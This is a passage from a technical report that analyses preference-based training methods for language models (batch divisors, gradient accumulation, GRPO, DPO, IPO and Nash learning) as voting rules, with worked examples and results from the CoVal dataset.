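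A divisor that varies from batch to batch can change the voting rule. The calculations from here to the discussion of gradient accumulation are derived in this report and are not published results.

### Dividing by the number of untied pairs

Suppose each batch contains four pairs, ties add nothing to the loss, and the program divides each batch's loss by its number of untied pairs. An untied pair has a weight of 1 if the other three pairs in its batch are ties, and 1/4 if none of them are. Its label therefore counts four times as much in the first case.

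Suppose two batches of labels cover the same pair, X and Y. The first contains one label for X and three ties, and the second contains one label for X and three for Y.

| Divisor | Weight for X | Weight for Y | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.41 in favour of Y |
| Untied pairs in the batch | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.51 in favour of X |

The varying divisor violates anonymity. If the annotator whose label is batched with the ties swaps opinions with one of Y's supporters, Y takes the lead by 1.5 to 0.5, although the votes are still 3 to 2. With the fixed divisor, the swap doesn't change the totals.

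If the program reshuffles the labels at random, every untied label is equally likely to share a batch with ties, so the varying divisor adds noise but does not favour either side on average. The bias remains when batches are not random, for instance when each one holds a single annotator's ballot. An annotator who rates four responses 5, 5, 5 and 1 produces three untied pairs, each with a weight of 1/3, while one who rates them 5, 4, 3 and 2 produces six, each with a weight of 1/6. Some developers may want this, since it gives both ballots the same total weight. InstructGPT's division by the number of comparisons per prompt worked similarly.

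### Weights that cancel

Random batches are no protection when a label's own weight is part of the divisor. Developers who want to give each annotator an equal vote can multiply the loss on each label by a weight. If the program then divides by the sum of the weights in the batch, the influence of label i is

w_i / Σ w_j, summed over every label j in the batch.

With one label per batch, this is w_i / w_i = 1, so the weights cancel and every label counts equally.

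As batches get larger, the labels' influence approaches what their weights intend only gradually. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of light labels, with a weight of 1, and heavy labels, with a weight of 9. The light labels should have 10 per cent of the influence. With batches of two, a quarter of the batches contain only light labels, so those labels get all of the influence in them. Half the batches are mixed, and the light label gets a tenth of the influence in those. Light labels therefore have 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 30 per cent, of the influence overall.

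The table also covers the earlier example in which one of ten annotators supplies 910 of 1,000 labels. If each annotator had an equal vote, that person would have 10 per cent of the influence. Both columns are calculated for batches of labels drawn independently at random.

| Labels per batch | Light kind's share | Prolific annotator's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 30.0% | 83.0% |
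| 4 | 17.1% | 69.5% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 50.1% |
| 32 | 10.5% | 16.4% |
| No limit | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With eight labels per batch, one prolific annotator gets half the influence, even if the developer thinks each annotator has one vote. That share falls slowly as batches get larger, because many batches contain only that annotator's labels. The relevant batch size is the number of labels whose weights the program adds together, which may be only the part of a batch that fits on one processor.

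Batch size can also decide the winner. Suppose 60 per cent of the labels are light and always favour X, while the rest are heavy and always favour Y. X then wins by 60 to 40 in batches of one but loses by 41 to 59 in batches of two.

Reinforcement fails too, even with random batches. In the next table, two teams of annotators each supply 100,000 labels on the same pair, and the program rescales the weights in batches of two.

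| | Light labels for X and Y | Heavy labels for X and Y | X's share, rescaled in batches | X's share, intended weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 51,000 and 49,000 | None | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Second team | 0 and 50,000 | 36,000 and 14,000 | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| Both teams | 51,000 and 99,000 | 36,000 and 14,000 | 49.2% | 62.5% |

X wins in each team but loses when developers pool the labels, because pooling changes which labels share a batch. In the second team alone, a heavy label counts on average 2.33 times as much as a light one, but in the pooled data it counts only twice as much. The second team's labels then go against X by 52 to 48, and X's lead in the first team is too small to make up the difference.

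A fixed divisor for the whole dataset solves both problems. For weighted labels, it can be the batch size times the average weight. If weights of 1 and 9 are equally common and each batch has two labels, the divisor is always 10, so a light label always counts for 0.1 and a heavy one for 0.9. The drawback is less even training, because a batch of two heavy labels now has nine times the total weight of a batch of two light ones. Developers who want even steps can instead draw labels with probability proportional to their weights and count each drawn label equally. Many training programs also cap the size of each step, which can again reduce the influence of heavy batches.

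### A mean of means

A similar error in gradient accumulation went uncorrected for years in common training software. Gradient accumulation imitates a large batch on hardware that can hold only a small one. The program processes several small batches and adds up the changes computed from each before updating the model. *Gradient accumulation*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that maintains the widely used Transformers library, gives the example of 4 batches of 8, which make an effective batch of 32.

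The error arose in ordinary language modelling, where the loss is an average over tokens, the words or word fragments that a model predicts. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* explains it with 16 tokens, 10 in one small batch and 6 in another. Averaging each batch and then averaging the two results gives each of the 10 tokens a weight of 1/20 and each of the 6 a weight of 1/12, whereas every token would have a weight of 1/16 in a single batch. A GitHub issue describes a more extreme case, with samples of 11 and 101 tokens. The model cannot be trained on the first token of each, which leaves 10 and 100, so each token in the short sample counts ten times as much as each token in the long one.

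Daniel and Michael Han (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, credit a researcher called Zhaofeng with noticing the error in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. Some developers had blamed rounding. The Hans kept the effective batch size at 16 and found that the reported loss rose with the number of accumulation steps. The loss curves matched when they removed the divisor, which suggested that the division was the cause. The distance between the trained weights and those produced by full-batch training also grew with the number of steps, from 0.0196 to 0.0286.

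Their proof that the faulty method always reports a higher loss assumes that every text has the same total loss, which gives short texts a higher loss per token. If short texts instead had a lower loss per token, the faulty average would be too low. The reweighting occurs in either case, unless the small batches contain equal numbers of tokens.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes the correction, which is to add up the loss over all the accumulated batches and divide once by their total number of non-padding tokens. The company shipped its first fix within a day, but the new divisor counted too many tokens. Hugging Face's later change to the library, *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses*, corrected the count.

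### How preference-training libraries average

The error is less of a risk for DPO, because its loss has one term for each pair of responses, however many tokens they contain. If small batches have the same number of pairs, averaging the loss within each batch and then across batches gives the same result as averaging over all the pairs at once.

NVIDIA's NeMo RL library avoids the problem by dividing its DPO loss by the number of valid pairs in the whole effective batch (*Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions*). How the program splits that batch into smaller ones therefore makes no difference. But the divisor can still vary from one effective batch to the next. If a developer marked ties as invalid, the only valid label in a batch with three ties would again count four times as much as a label in a full batch of four.

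The DPO program in Hugging Face's TRL library inherits from the general Trainer in Transformers, according to *DPO Trainer*. Trainer divides the loss by the number of accumulation steps unless the loss function uses the total count, according to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*. For a loss that averages over pairs, dividing by the number of steps is correct as long as every small batch is full. If batches hold eight pairs and the last one holds a single pair, that pair counts eight times as much as each of the others in the same update. This hardly matters in a large dataset, but a developer who filters pairs inside each batch could create the same imbalance throughout training.

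### GRPO and the size of a preference

Some reinforcement learning methods normalise the rewards themselves. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of G responses, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. The advantage of response i, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability, is

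A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Adding 10 to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by 10, therefore has no effect. Like standard RLHF, GRPO has a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the reference model.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out how GRPO's normalisation combines preferences. In a group of two, each reward lies half the gap away from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap. Dividing one by the other gives the better response an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or by 10.

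This normalisation turns rewards back into votes. If one randomly chosen annotator scores both responses, the expected advantage of a response is its average vote margin against the current model's other outputs. That amounts to a Borda score computed against the model's own outputs. Vojnovic and Yun note that Nash learning from human feedback, which also trains on pairwise preferences, uses the same quantity.

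In very large groups, the sample mean and standard deviation of the rewards approach their true values for the current model. The advantage is then the reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This preserves the relative sizes of the reward gaps between three or more responses but removes their overall scale.

Vojnovic and Yun next look for models that further training would leave unchanged, ignoring GRPO's cap on how far one update can move a probability. Let a(x) be the expected advantage of response x minus the average expected advantage across the model's outputs. Any response that the model still produces satisfies

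π(x) = π_ref(x) / (1 − a(x)/β).

In standard RLHF, π(x) is instead proportional to π_ref(x)·e^(r(x)/β). Statisticians call this logarithmic pooling because it adds the logarithms of the two sources of preference. GRPO does not pool them this way, partly because its penalty acts like a different measure of distance between the models during training.

The choice of penalty has a visible effect when annotators are split. Suppose 60 per cent of them prefer x to y, the reference model makes y six times as likely as x, groups contain two responses and β is 0.04. Vojnovic and Yun's formula gives x a final probability of 83 per cent. With the penalty that standard RLHF uses, the same votes would give x 96 per cent.

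Dividing by the spread has a larger effect when a reward model scores the responses and groups are large. With only two possible answers, the size of the reward gap cancels out. At β = 0.04, the better answer gets a probability above 99.8 per cent even if its reward is only 0.01 higher, provided the reference model can produce it at all. Standard RLHF would multiply its odds by only 1.28. Vojnovic and Yun show that subtracting the mean without dividing gives the same reward term as RLHF, and that changing the penalty as well restores RLHF's way of combining preferences.

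### Dropping the division

When one reward model scores every response, dividing by the spread changes how much each prompt counts in training the shared network, but not the order of the responses to a prompt. Suppose a formal answer scores 4 points above a casual one on one prompt, while the casual answer scores 0.1 higher on each of two similar prompts. With groups of two, GRPO favours casual answers by two prompts to one, whereas without the division it would favour formal answers by 4 to 0.2.

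Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* credits *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) with showing that dividing by the standard deviation causes a bias linked to question difficulty. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, a question the model gets right half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. On a question it gets right 99 per cent of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and a wrong answer has an advantage of about −10. A mistake on the easier question therefore counts about ten times as much, whereas without the division it would count only about twice as much. The division magnifies a rare success on a hard question in the same way.

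That paper's remedy, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. TRL still divides by the group's spread by default, but developers can turn this off or divide by the whole batch's spread instead. Dividing by the batch's spread preserves the relative size of rewards within a batch, though a prompt's weight still depends on the other prompts in the batch. Without any division, the scale of the rewards affects the size of the updates, so a reward model with large outputs can make training unstable.

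The original GRPO loss also averaged over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses, so a token in a short response counted for more than one in a long response. According to Hugging Face, this favours short answers among the good ones and long answers among the bad ones. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead. TRL's default divides by the number of tokens in the whole accumulated batch, but its "bnpo" option divides by the number in each local batch. This brings back the mean-of-means problem, and TRL's documentation warns that the results can then depend on the local batch size.

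TRL now sets β to 0 by default, so many GRPO runs have no reference penalty. In those runs, the difference between the two penalties disappears, but the division still affects how much influence each prompt has relative to the others.

### Putting voters on one scale

Social choice theorists have long considered similar adjustments to people's utilities. Relative utilitarianism, which Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens axiomatised in 1999, rescales each voter's utilities to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, then adds them up. Variance voting instead gives each voter's utilities the same variance. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend it in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) as a way to weigh moral theories that measure value on different scales.

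GRPO's formula also sets the variance to 1, but usually after a reward model or a weighted sum has combined the opinions. The order of these two steps can change the winner. In an earlier example, three annotators rated X at 5 and Y at 4, and two rated X at 1 and Y at 5. Here we add a third response, Z, which the first three rate at 1 and the other two at 3.

| Method | X | Y | Z | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
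| X and Y only, ratings added | 17 | 22 | – | Y |
| X and Y only, each annotator rescaled to 0–1 | 3 | 2 | – | X |
| X and Y only, each annotator's variance set to 1 | 1 | −1 | – | X |
| All three, ratings added | 17 | 22 | 9 | Y |
| All three, each annotator rescaled to 0–1 | 3 | 4.25 | 1 | Y |
| All three, each annotator's variance set to 1 | 0.49 | 3.63 | −4.12 | Y |

With two responses, either form of rescaling is equivalent to majority rule, for the same reason that GRPO keeps only the sign in groups of two. Adding a third response, Z, makes it possible to measure how large each annotator considers the difference between X and Y. The three who prefer X consider it small, so Y wins. The order of X and Y therefore depends on whether Z is present, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

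Rescaling stops annotators from gaining influence by stretching their ratings, but it does not prevent other kinds of misreporting. If X's three supporters falsely rate Y at 1, X wins among the three responses under both forms of rescaling.

Rescaling also inflates weak preferences. This is acceptable if the differences in ratings mostly reflect how people use the scale. But if they reflect real differences in need, as with the students who needed to know about financial aid, rescaling removes the information we need if we care about average utility.

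### Normalising several rewards separately

Developers often train on several rewards at once, such as one for accuracy and another for format. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total. *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward within the group, adding the results, and then normalising across the batch. If each reward stands for a voter, normalising the rewards within the group and adding them is variance voting among the sampled responses. In the table above, GRPO corresponds to the rows that add ratings, and GDPO corresponds to the rows that set each annotator's variance to 1. GDPO would therefore push a model towards X if the group contained only X and Y, but towards Y if the group also contained Z.

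The argument for normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, is that GRPO loses information. In a group of two responses, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so a response that satisfies two criteria gets no more credit than one that satisfies a single criterion. Under GDPO, before the final normalisation, the better response scores 2 if it wins on both criteria and 1 if it wins on one and ties on the other. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves more generally that GRPO cannot distinguish responses with the same weighted total, whereas the result of separate normalisation depends on each reward.

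*Decomposer* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model that converts sheet music into programs, notes that rewards with high variance can also dominate the total, even when developers give the other rewards substantial weight. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds that opposed rewards can nearly cancel, leaving a tiny spread in the totals to divide by. Suppose one annotator gives X a utility of 1 and Y a utility of 0, while another gives X 0 and Y 0.98. The totals differ by 0.02, yet GRPO gives X an advantage of 1 and Y an advantage of −1, as if X were clearly better, while GDPO scores the pair as a tie.

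Separate normalisation has the same weakness as variance voting. If a reward barely varies within a group, dividing by its spread magnifies differences that may be noise. Programs add a small constant to the divisor to prevent division by zero. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), that constant is only 0.0001, so a reward with a spread of 0.01 would still have 99 per cent of its full strength.

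The same paper points out that positively correlated rewards reinforce one another in the sum. If two of three criteria measure nearly the same thing, that quality gets about twice the weight of the third. Correcting for this makes sense for overlapping criteria, but it would be harder to justify for annotators, since people who agree are supposed to add up to a majority.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more broadly that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly and leaves conflicting preferences competing within one model. Giving rewards equal variance is indeed a choice of weights, because it divides each reward by its spread within each group. A voter's influence per point of utility therefore depends on which responses the model happened to generate.

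Normalising against a longer record of rewards reduces that dependence. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) sort users into groups with similar preferences and normalise each reward by the mean and standard deviation of all past rewards for that group. If the past standard deviation is 0.2 and the current responses' rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.02, a response one current standard deviation above the current average gets an advantage 0.1 higher than an average response. Under GRPO, the difference would be 1. Small differences in reward therefore produce small differences in advantage, though using the past mean also shifts all the advantages on a prompt up or down together.

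In Wang and colleagues' main test, a language model predicted which of four films a user would watch next. The new method was right 65.8 per cent of the time, against 63.8 per cent for GRPO. They attribute the gain to GRPO's bias towards dominant preferences. That explanation is uncertain, because they define GRPO as comparing responses written for the same user, so the division already gives users with common and rare tastes the same spread. The model also saw each user's profile, so it could give different people different answers instead of settling their disagreements with one response.

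## Does DPO respond properly to an added voter?

Users of a language model see its responses but never its rewards, and how often each response appears depends on the reference model as well as on the annotators. Holliday and colleagues therefore treat DPO as a voting rule that takes the ballots and the reference model's probabilities for the responses, and outputs the trained model's probabilities. They call this a reference-dependent probabilistic voting rule, and the proof checker Lean has verified their theorems about it.

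Let u(x) = e^r(x) be the strength of response x, where r(x) is its Bradley–Terry reward. The earlier formula for DPO's result then becomes

π(x) = π_ref(x)·u(x)^(1/β) / Σ π_ref(z)·u(z)^(1/β), summed over all responses z.

At β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO work, the exponent is 10, so when one response is twice as strong as another, DPO multiplies its reference odds against the other by 1,024. A very large β leaves the reference model almost unchanged, while a very small β gives nearly all the probability to the strongest response.

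### When a first-place vote backfires

Monotonicity concerns annotators who change their ballots, while positive and negative involvement concern annotators who are added. Positive involvement requires that adding an annotator who ranks x first never lowers x's probability, and negative involvement requires that adding one who ranks x last never raises it. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) points out that a rule can satisfy either monotonicity or involvement without the other. Instant-runoff voting satisfies positive involvement but not monotonicity. DPO satisfies monotonicity but neither form of involvement.

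This is surprising, because DPO's rewards follow the Borda order and Borda satisfies both. With m responses, a new ballot that ranks x first adds m − 1 votes to x's Borda score and at most m − 2 to any other response's, so x's lead over every rival grows. Proportional Borda turns these leads directly into probabilities by multiplying π_ref(x) by e^(η·Borda(x)) for a fixed η > 0. This rule passes both tests.

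DPO can respond improperly to an added voter because its probabilities depend on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as the order of the rewards. In an example from Holliday and colleagues, three annotators rank X, Z, Y; Z, X, Y; and Z, Y, X. A fourth then joins and ranks X, Y, Z.

| | Three annotators | Four annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Borda scores of X, Y and Z | 3, 1, 5 | 5, 2, 5 |
| Strength of X divided by strength of Y | 3.14 | 3.00 |
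| Strength of X divided by strength of Z | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The new ballot increases X's lead over Y in Borda score from 2 to 3 but reduces its lead in strength. The ballot contains Y's first win over Z, the strongest response, and the earlier rewards implied a probability of only 9 per cent for that win. Relative to Z, Y's strength rises by a factor of 3.29 and X's by 3.14.

The reference model determines which of these changes matters. If it produces all three responses equally often and β is 0.1, the new ballot raises X's probability from almost zero to 50 per cent, because X now ties with Z. If it instead makes Y 75,000 times as likely as X, and Z so rare that its probability stays negligible after training, only the change between X and Y matters, and the new ballot cuts X's probability from 56 to 44 per cent.

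The fourth annotator could do much better by lying about the other two responses, since the ballot X, Z, Y would raise X's probability to 99.8 per cent. Holliday and Pacuit similarly note that in an election, a voter whose honest ballot would hurt their favourite candidate may be able to vote strategically instead of staying at home. They think violations matter even if everyone votes honestly, because clear support for a candidate should not count against that candidate.

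Holliday and colleagues prove that DPO violates both forms of involvement at every β, even when everyone submits a full ranking. They found an example in CoVal, using the open model Mistral-Nemo as the reference. The model gave one of four responses nearly all the probability and another, b, only about 1 in 10^14. The annotators supported b strongly enough that DPO with β = 0.1 raised its probability to 87 per cent. Adding one more annotator, who ranked b first, reduced that to 27 per cent. If a single rival holds the remaining probability, a fall of only a quarter in b's relative strength can produce this drop, because DPO with β = 0.1 raises relative strength to the tenth power. On another prompt, with a different reference model, adding an annotator who ranked a response last raised that response's probability from 7 to 99.9 per cent.

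### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

The main alternative that Holliday and colleagues examine doesn't use rewards. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) first train a preference model to predict how likely a randomly chosen annotator is to prefer one response to another. They then set up a game in which two language models each write a response and the preference model's prediction is the payoff. They aim to find a model that wins at least half the time against any opponent. When both players use such a model, the game is at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy.

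In practice, developers also penalise distance from the reference model, with a setting τ that plays the role of β. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), this penalty guarantees that the game has only one equilibrium. The trained probabilities satisfy

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x)·e^(m(x)/(2τ)),

where m(x) is x's average vote margin, as a share of the votes, against responses from the trained model itself. In DPO, the annotators' ballots alone determine the factor that multiplies π_ref(x). Here the factor also depends on the final model.

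Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that without the penalty, the result is a maximal lottery, a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. It gives all the probability to a Condorcet winner if there is one. When majority preferences form a symmetrical cycle, it divides the probability equally, whereas RLHF could turn a tiny accidental difference in rewards into a strong bias towards one response.

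The table shows the results of both formulas for the five-annotator profile, in which A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner. The reference model produces all three responses equally often.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 37.8% | 51.3% | 10.9% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 4.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Nash learning, τ = 0.125 | 58.8% | 34.5% | 6.7% |
| Nash learning, τ = 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
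| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Munos and colleagues argue that Nash learning is less sensitive to small shifts in opinion. In their example of a near-cycle, its mixture of responses changes gradually as the population changes, while the response with the highest reward switches suddenly. Kim and colleagues show that this advantage disappears with two responses, because without a penalty both Nash learning and reward maximization put all the probability on the majority's choice, however small the majority. A weak penalty changes this very little. In Nash learning with τ = 0.008, a 3 to 2 vote multiplies the reference odds by about 270,000, compared with 58 for DPO at β = 0.1.

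Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a theorem that only maximal lotteries satisfy probabilistic versions of Arrow's conditions. Holliday and colleagues are unconvinced by a similar argument from axioms, because they don't find its axioms clearly more compelling than monotonicity, which Nash learning can violate.

### Moving a response up can lower its probability

Social choice theorists already knew that maximal lotteries violate monotonicity. Holliday and colleagues found that Nash learning satisfies it exactly when the strength of the penalty, τ, is at least 1/8, provided every annotator submits a ranking, with or without ties. If annotators may leave some pairs unjudged, the threshold is 3/8. Munos and colleagues tried values from 0.005 to 0.02, all far below both thresholds, and reported results for 0.008.

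An example adapted from the proof shows what goes wrong. Nine annotators rank X, Y, Z and a tenth ranks Y, X, Z. The reference model strongly favours Z, so training with τ = 0.01 produces the first row of probabilities below. The tenth annotator then moves X above Y, making the ranking unanimous.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine annotators rank X first | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| All ten rank X first | 37% | 7% | 56% |

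The change makes Y rarer, which hurts X relative to Z because X beats Y and Z loses to it. If a unanimous win counts as a margin of 1, X's margin against Y is about 2 higher than Z's. When the opponent is X or Z, X's margin is only 1 higher, because one of the two is compared with itself and ties. X's average lead over Z therefore shrinks as Y becomes rarer. This indirect effect outweighs the improvement in X's record against Y, so Z gains even though everyone ranks it last.

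This example needs reference probabilities as small as 10^−24, but monotonicity can also fail without them. On one CoVal prompt, with equal reference probabilities for all four responses and τ = 0.01, when one annotator moved a response up, its probability fell from 73 to 53 per cent. Nash learning also violates both forms of involvement for every value of τ.

### Does the order of training matter?

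Developers often train a model in several rounds, each starting from the result of the last. A rule is commutative if two rounds of data give the same final model in either order. Holliday and colleagues take the commutativity axiom from Bayesian epistemology, the study of how beliefs should change with evidence. Someone who learns two facts should end up with the same beliefs whichever they learned first.

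DPO is commutative because each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends only on that round's ballots, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The order of the rounds therefore doesn't affect the result. In this respect DPO resembles a generalised Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior belief.

Training in two rounds still gives a different result from training once on the pooled labels. Suppose two batches of labels each favour x over y by 3 to 2. If developers pool them, DPO with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of x over y by about 58. If they train on one batch and use the result as the reference model for the other, each round multiplies the odds by about 58, for a total of about 3,300. Splitting the same labels into more rounds therefore gives them more influence. Proportional Borda with a fixed η avoids this because the scores from separate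 batches add up to the pooled scores.

Nash learning is not commutative at any τ. Suppose one batch contains three rankings that form a majority cycle (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) and the other contains the single ranking A, B, C. The reference probabilities are equal and τ is 0.5. Training on the cycle first leaves the probabilities equal, and training on the single ranking then gives A, B and C probabilities of 58, 25 and 17 per cent. In the opposite order, the model already gives A the highest probability when it is trained on the cycle, and the final probabilities are 59, 22 and 19 per cent.

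The difference can be much larger with a weaker penalty. On one CoVal prompt, with equal reference probabilities and τ = 0.01, training on two groups of annotators one after the other gave one response a probability of 98 per cent, while reversing the order gave a different response almost 100 per cent. This matters for methods that repeatedly anchor the model to earlier versions of itself, such as the one in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), though they don't necessarily use different annotators' ballots at each step.

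### How often do the failures occur?

Most of the evidence comes from the CoVal dataset (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026). OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and asked them to rank four responses to each of up to 20 prompts. The prompts, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, were artificial and chosen to involve values. A language model wrote the responses to represent different views of the ideal answer, so CoVal probably contains more principled disagreement than most preference datasets.

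Holliday and colleagues tested Nash learning on all 1,399 profiles and DPO on the 1,320 with a finite Bradley–Terry solution. The profiles average about 17 annotators each. The reference probabilities came from three open models, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral-Nemo. The researchers tested involvement by removing annotators one at a time, and monotonicity by moving one response up or down on one person's ballot. They counted a violation only if it changed a probability by at least 1 percentage point.

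The middle column below covers only profiles in which a single annotator could change a relevant probability by at least that much. The ranges show the results for the three reference models.

| Method and property | Violations among profiles one annotator can sway | Violations among all profiles |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, involvement (β = 0.1) | 14–20% | 1.2–1.7% |
| Nash learning, involvement (τ = 0.01) | 4–10% | 0.4–1.1% |
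| Nash learning, monotonicity (τ = 0.01) | 3–7% | 0.4–1.0% |
| Nash learning, commutativity (τ = 0.01) | Not applicable | At least 18–21% |

Most median violations of involvement and monotonicity were between about 5 and 10 percentage points. Commutativity violations were more common and larger. Where they occurred, changing the order moved a median of at least 35 per cent of the total probability. The true rate of commutativity violations may be higher, because the researchers checked only some of the ways to divide each profile into two groups.

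Holliday and colleagues prefer the middle column because a rule might rarely misuse a ballot only because single ballots rarely matter. But a profile counts as a violation if even one of its annotators' ballots has the wrong effect, so the chance that a randomly chosen influential ballot has the wrong effect could be much lower than 14 to 20 per cent.

DPO's failures also depend heavily on lopsided reference probabilities. When the researchers gave all four responses equal probability, DPO's involvement violations were negligible, though Nash learning's remained large. The probabilities are lopsided partly because they are measured for complete texts, and the probabilities of long texts can differ by many powers of ten. Users care more about the kind of answer than its exact wording, and a model's probabilities for different kinds of answer are probably less extreme. Making the reference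 probabilities less concentrated reduced the size of some violations but did not eliminate any type.

Changing the penalty helps in some cases. At τ = 0.1, the researchers found no monotonicity or involvement violations of at least 1 point for Nash learning on CoVal. At that setting, however, a 3 to 2 vote multiplies the reference odds by only 2.7. For DPO, violations became rare at β = 0.01, where the votes overwhelm most differences between reference probabilities.

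### Do trained models fail in the same way?

The formulas assume that each response's probability can change freely. To test this, Holliday and colleagues trained a separate small set of added weights for each CoVal profile that the DPO formula predicted would noticeably change the reference model. The trained models closely matched the formula, reproducing 18 of 19 predicted involvement violations for Qwen2.5, 20 of 21 for Qwen3, and all 27 for Mistral-Nemo.

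Training on one profile at a time removes most of the interference between prompts that occurs in practice. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 on 154 profiles together, its probabilities moved further from the formula's predictions, especially on profiles with a large predicted change. The experiments therefore confirm that DPO itself can produce these failures, but they don't measure how often the failures would occur in a model trained on a full dataset.

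Nash learning matched its formula less well. The experiments used Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' training algorithm, in which the model competes against a blend of its current and original versions, but set the original's share to zero. In some cases the formula gave nearly all the probability to a popular response that the reference model almost never produced, while training favoured a less popular response that was more likely from the start. Changing the training settings did not fix this. Monotonicity and involvement violations were still infrequent and mostly small, but large commutativity violations appeared in at least a third of the predicted cases. Arguments for Nash learning based on the virtues of maximal lotteries may therefore not apply to the models that training produces.

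### Do rare failures matter?

Holliday and Pacuit describe two ways to judge a rule that sometimes violates monotonicity or involvement. One view is that the violations are a serious problem only if they are frequent enough. The other is that even a rare violation suggests the rule chooses winners on a mistaken principle, which casts doubt on its other results too. Holliday and colleagues think the violations should reduce confidence in how well DPO and Nash learning reflect human preferences, but they do not call either method fundamentally misconceived.

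On the first view, DPO's involvement failures look minor for a developer with many annotators per prompt and a reference model that doesn't strongly favour one answer. They are more worrying when the panel is small, β is low and the reference model rarely gives one of the answers, because a single ballot can then decide what users see. The commutativity failures of Nash learning are harder to dismiss as rare, at least for developers who train on different groups of annotators in turn.

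The second view is more convincing when annotators are voters than when they are sources of evidence. In the four-annotator example, the new ballot ranks X first, but it also ranks Y above Z. If the ballots are noisy evidence of quality, Y's unexpected win over a strong rival is a reason to raise the estimate of Y, and X can reasonably fall slightly relative to Y. If the fourth annotator is entitled to a say in the outcome, it is hard to justify counting a first-place vote for X against X.

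## Would another loss or a larger model remove the failures?

Identity Preference Optimization, or IPO, keeps DPO's setup but replaces its logarithmic loss with a squared one. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced it. Let h(x) = log[π(x)/π_ref(x)]. For a label that puts x over y, the loss is

(h(x) − h(y) − 1/(2τ))²,

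where τ plays the role of β. This is lowest when training raises the log odds of x over y by exactly 1/(2τ), so overshooting costs as much as falling short.

Suppose n annotators each rank the same m responses. Setting the slope for h(x) to zero gives

Σ [n·(h(x) − h(y)) − (votes for x over y − votes for y over x)/(2τ)] = 0, summed over every rival y.

Solving for h shows that its gaps are proportional to gaps in Borda score:

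h(x) − h(y) = (Borda(x) − Borda(y)) / (τ·m·n).

Holliday and colleagues prove this result, which makes IPO a form of proportional Borda with η = 1/(τmn). DPO matches only the order of the Borda scores, while IPO also matches their spacing. IPO also always has a finite minimum. With two responses and τ = 0.1, IPO multiplies the reference odds by 2.7 for a 3 to 2 vote and by 148 for a 5 to 0 vote, whereas with DPO the multiplier has no limit in the second case. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives this limit on IPO as a reason to prefer the squared loss.

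The same restraint can keep a unanimous choice less likely than the alternative. If the reference model makes y 1,000 times as likely as x, y is still nearly 7 times as likely after training on five votes to none for x. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes the general point that IPO ranks every pair correctly only if 1/(2τ) is large enough to overcome the reference model's bias in every pair.

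IPO doesn't fully fix DPO's problem with added voters either. Proportional Borda passes the involvement tests when η is fixed, but under IPO η shrinks as annotators join. Suppose one annotator ranks X, Y, Z, and then a second joins who ranks X, Z, Y. X's average lead over Z falls from 2 points to 1.5. Suppose also that τ is 0.1 and that the reference model makes Z 400 times as likely as X and almost never produces Y. X's probability then falls from 66 to 27 per cent, even though the second annotator ranked X first. Holliday and colleagues propose a variant, Borda-IPO, that keeps η fixed by calculating the Borda scores first and using η times their difference as the target for each pair.

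### Which losses follow Borda?

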